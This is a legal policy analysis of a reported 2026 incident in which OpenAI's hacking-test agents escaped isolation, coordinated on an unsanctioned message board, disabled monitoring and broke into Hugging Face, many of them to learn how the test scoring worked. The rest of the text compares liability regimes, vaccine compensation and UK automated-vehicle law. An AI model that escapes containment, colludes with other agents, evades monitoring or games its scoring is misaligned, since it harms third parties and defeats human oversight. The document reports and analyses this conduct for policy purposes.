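In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype "not intended for release".

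METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behavior and reasoning. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which a court would most need to know about in a negligence case.

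California sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. A public interest law nonprofit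 has also sued over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

Many AI rules begin to apply only when a company releases a product, and this harm occurred during an internal evaluation.

| Rule | Does it apply to internal tests? | Effect on this case |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | No, the product must be on the market or in service | None |
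| EU AI Act | Generally not for an unreleased model | OpenAI did notify EU authorities |
| Texas HB 149 | No penalties before deployment | None |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary review before a planned release | None |
| California SB 53 | Excludes this kind of evaluation, according to KQED | No report required |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Probably, as a loss of control | A report within 72 hours |
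| ARCH Act (proposed) | Yes, it covers development | Probably none, because of its high threshold |
| Negligence | Yes | Hugging Face would have to prove carelessness and a recoverable loss |
| California unfair competition and nuisance law | Yes | The pending suit |

A presumption of causation would have changed little, because OpenAI acknowledges that its agents caused the incident. Haykel's proposed presumption would matter more. If Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had departed from best practices for containing dangerous models, OpenAI would have to prove that its safeguards were reasonable. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which could help show such a departure.

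Because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, a broad safe harbor that shielded developers from liability for all harm from "documented testing" might have left Hugging Face without a claim. A well-drafted safe harbor would keep test results from being used against the developer but still allow claims by people the test harmed. Leniency like the EPA's would not have applied, because Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

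Regulatory approval could have prevented the break-in only if it had been required for the experiment itself. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and undergo inspections, whether or not they plan to sell anything. A similar rule could require an inspection before a developer tests hacking agents with their filters off. This would slow some useful safety research, so it would make sense only for tests that could seriously harm outsiders.

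Monitoring might have made the most difference. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. A duty to detect and report such near misses could have led to repairs about two months before the attack. A 72-hour deadline for reporting the attack itself would have expired after the attack was over, since California says it lasted about two and a half days. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

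Testing hacking agents with their filters off fits the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities better than releasing a chatbot does, because few companies run such tests. But the doctrine covers physical harm, and Hugging Face's losses may be mostly financial. Negligence law has a similar gap, since in 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak recover purely financial losses. A strict liability law meant for cases like this one would therefore have to cover both internal tests and financial harm. California's AB 316 at least stops OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense.

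OpenAI can probably afford to compensate Hugging Face, so mandatory insurance would have helped mainly if the insurer had inspected the test environment. An insurer that covers only released products would have no reason to inspect it. State law also bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues for unfair competition. Those penalties may be small, at up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, though the state could also try to count misleading statements to individual customers. Court-ordered changes to OpenAI's testing could cost it far more.

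The suit also shows how disclosures can become evidence. Boone reports that California cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring, and the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details about all the incidents it knows of, so withholding details was risky too. OpenAI points to its published reports as proof that it takes the problem seriously.

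### Vaccines in the United States

American vaccine law combines approval, surveillance and no-fault compensation. By the mid-1980s, families were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American makers stopped selling it, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

Congress created a compensation program for vaccine injuries in 1986. A tax on vaccines now funds it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Most injured people must apply to the program before they can sue the manufacturer. An official table lists injuries and the time within which each must appear, such as four hours for a severe allergic reaction. If an injury matches the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Other claimants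 have to prove causation, but no claimant has to prove carelessness or a defect.

People who reject the program's decision can still sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot claim a vaccine's design was defective. Preventing bad designs therefore depends mainly on approval and surveillance.

Surveillance worked well in the case of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that the FDA approved in August 1998. About 10,000 infants had received it in trials, and a few developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, but too few to establish a link. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the obstruction, and health officials suspended use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later research estimated the risk at about one in 10,000. Makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested them in trials of more than 60,000 infants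 each.

By mid-2025 the compensation program had paid more than $5 billion on about 12,000 claims, roughly half of those it had decided. According to government figures, it has compensated about one person per million doses since 2006. At an average of over $400,000 each, that costs less than 50 cents a dose. The no-fault program has not always been fast, however. The law set a target of 240 days for a first decision, but in 2014 the Government Accountability Office found that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years, although most of those filed since 2009 had taken one or two. The parties still disputed causation even though they did not have to argue about fault.

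Covid-19 vaccines fell under a separate program that combined broad immunity with a stricter standard of proof. By mid-2025 it had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims. A law that promised immunity to AI developers in return for a fund like this one would leave most victims without compensation.

### Automated vehicles in Britain

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, who do not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it has to establish liability under ordinary law. If it cannot prove a defect, or the manufacturer succeeds with the development-risk defense, the insurer bears the loss and spreads it across its premiums.

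The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds government authorization. Its safety principles must aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind an authorized vehicle remains responsible for how it drives, and can commit a crime if it withholds or falsifies safety information.

The 2024 act also provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent repeats, without assigning blame. They have legal powers to obtain evidence. By contrast, OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood examined, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

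The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet measure how well it works. The payment rule looks sound in principle because insurers can afford experts and combine evidence from many accidents.

### What AI law could borrow

An insurer of AI deployers could also pay victims first and then seek repayment from the developer. This works only if victims can identify the deployer. A car has a license plate, but an agent that attacks a server may leave no sign of who is running it. Britain has an industry-funded body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and AI insurers could set up a similar one for ordinary losses.

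A table of presumed injuries could work for common failures such as unauthorized payments or deleted files. Officials would need enough cases to know which losses an agent typically causes and how soon they appear, so they could not write a useful entry for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Flat contributions like the vaccine tax also depend on losses being small and frequent. A faulty model may harm thousands of people at once, while a bad vaccine dose injures only the person who receives it. A fund for rare disasters would have to collect most of its money afterward, as the nuclear pool does, and this works only if the contributors can still pay.

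Independent investigation is easier to borrow for AI than immunity for design defects, because a single serious incident, even one before release, can justify an investigation. Vaccine makers received immunity for products that had passed large trials and change little from dose to dose, while AI developers replace their models every few months.
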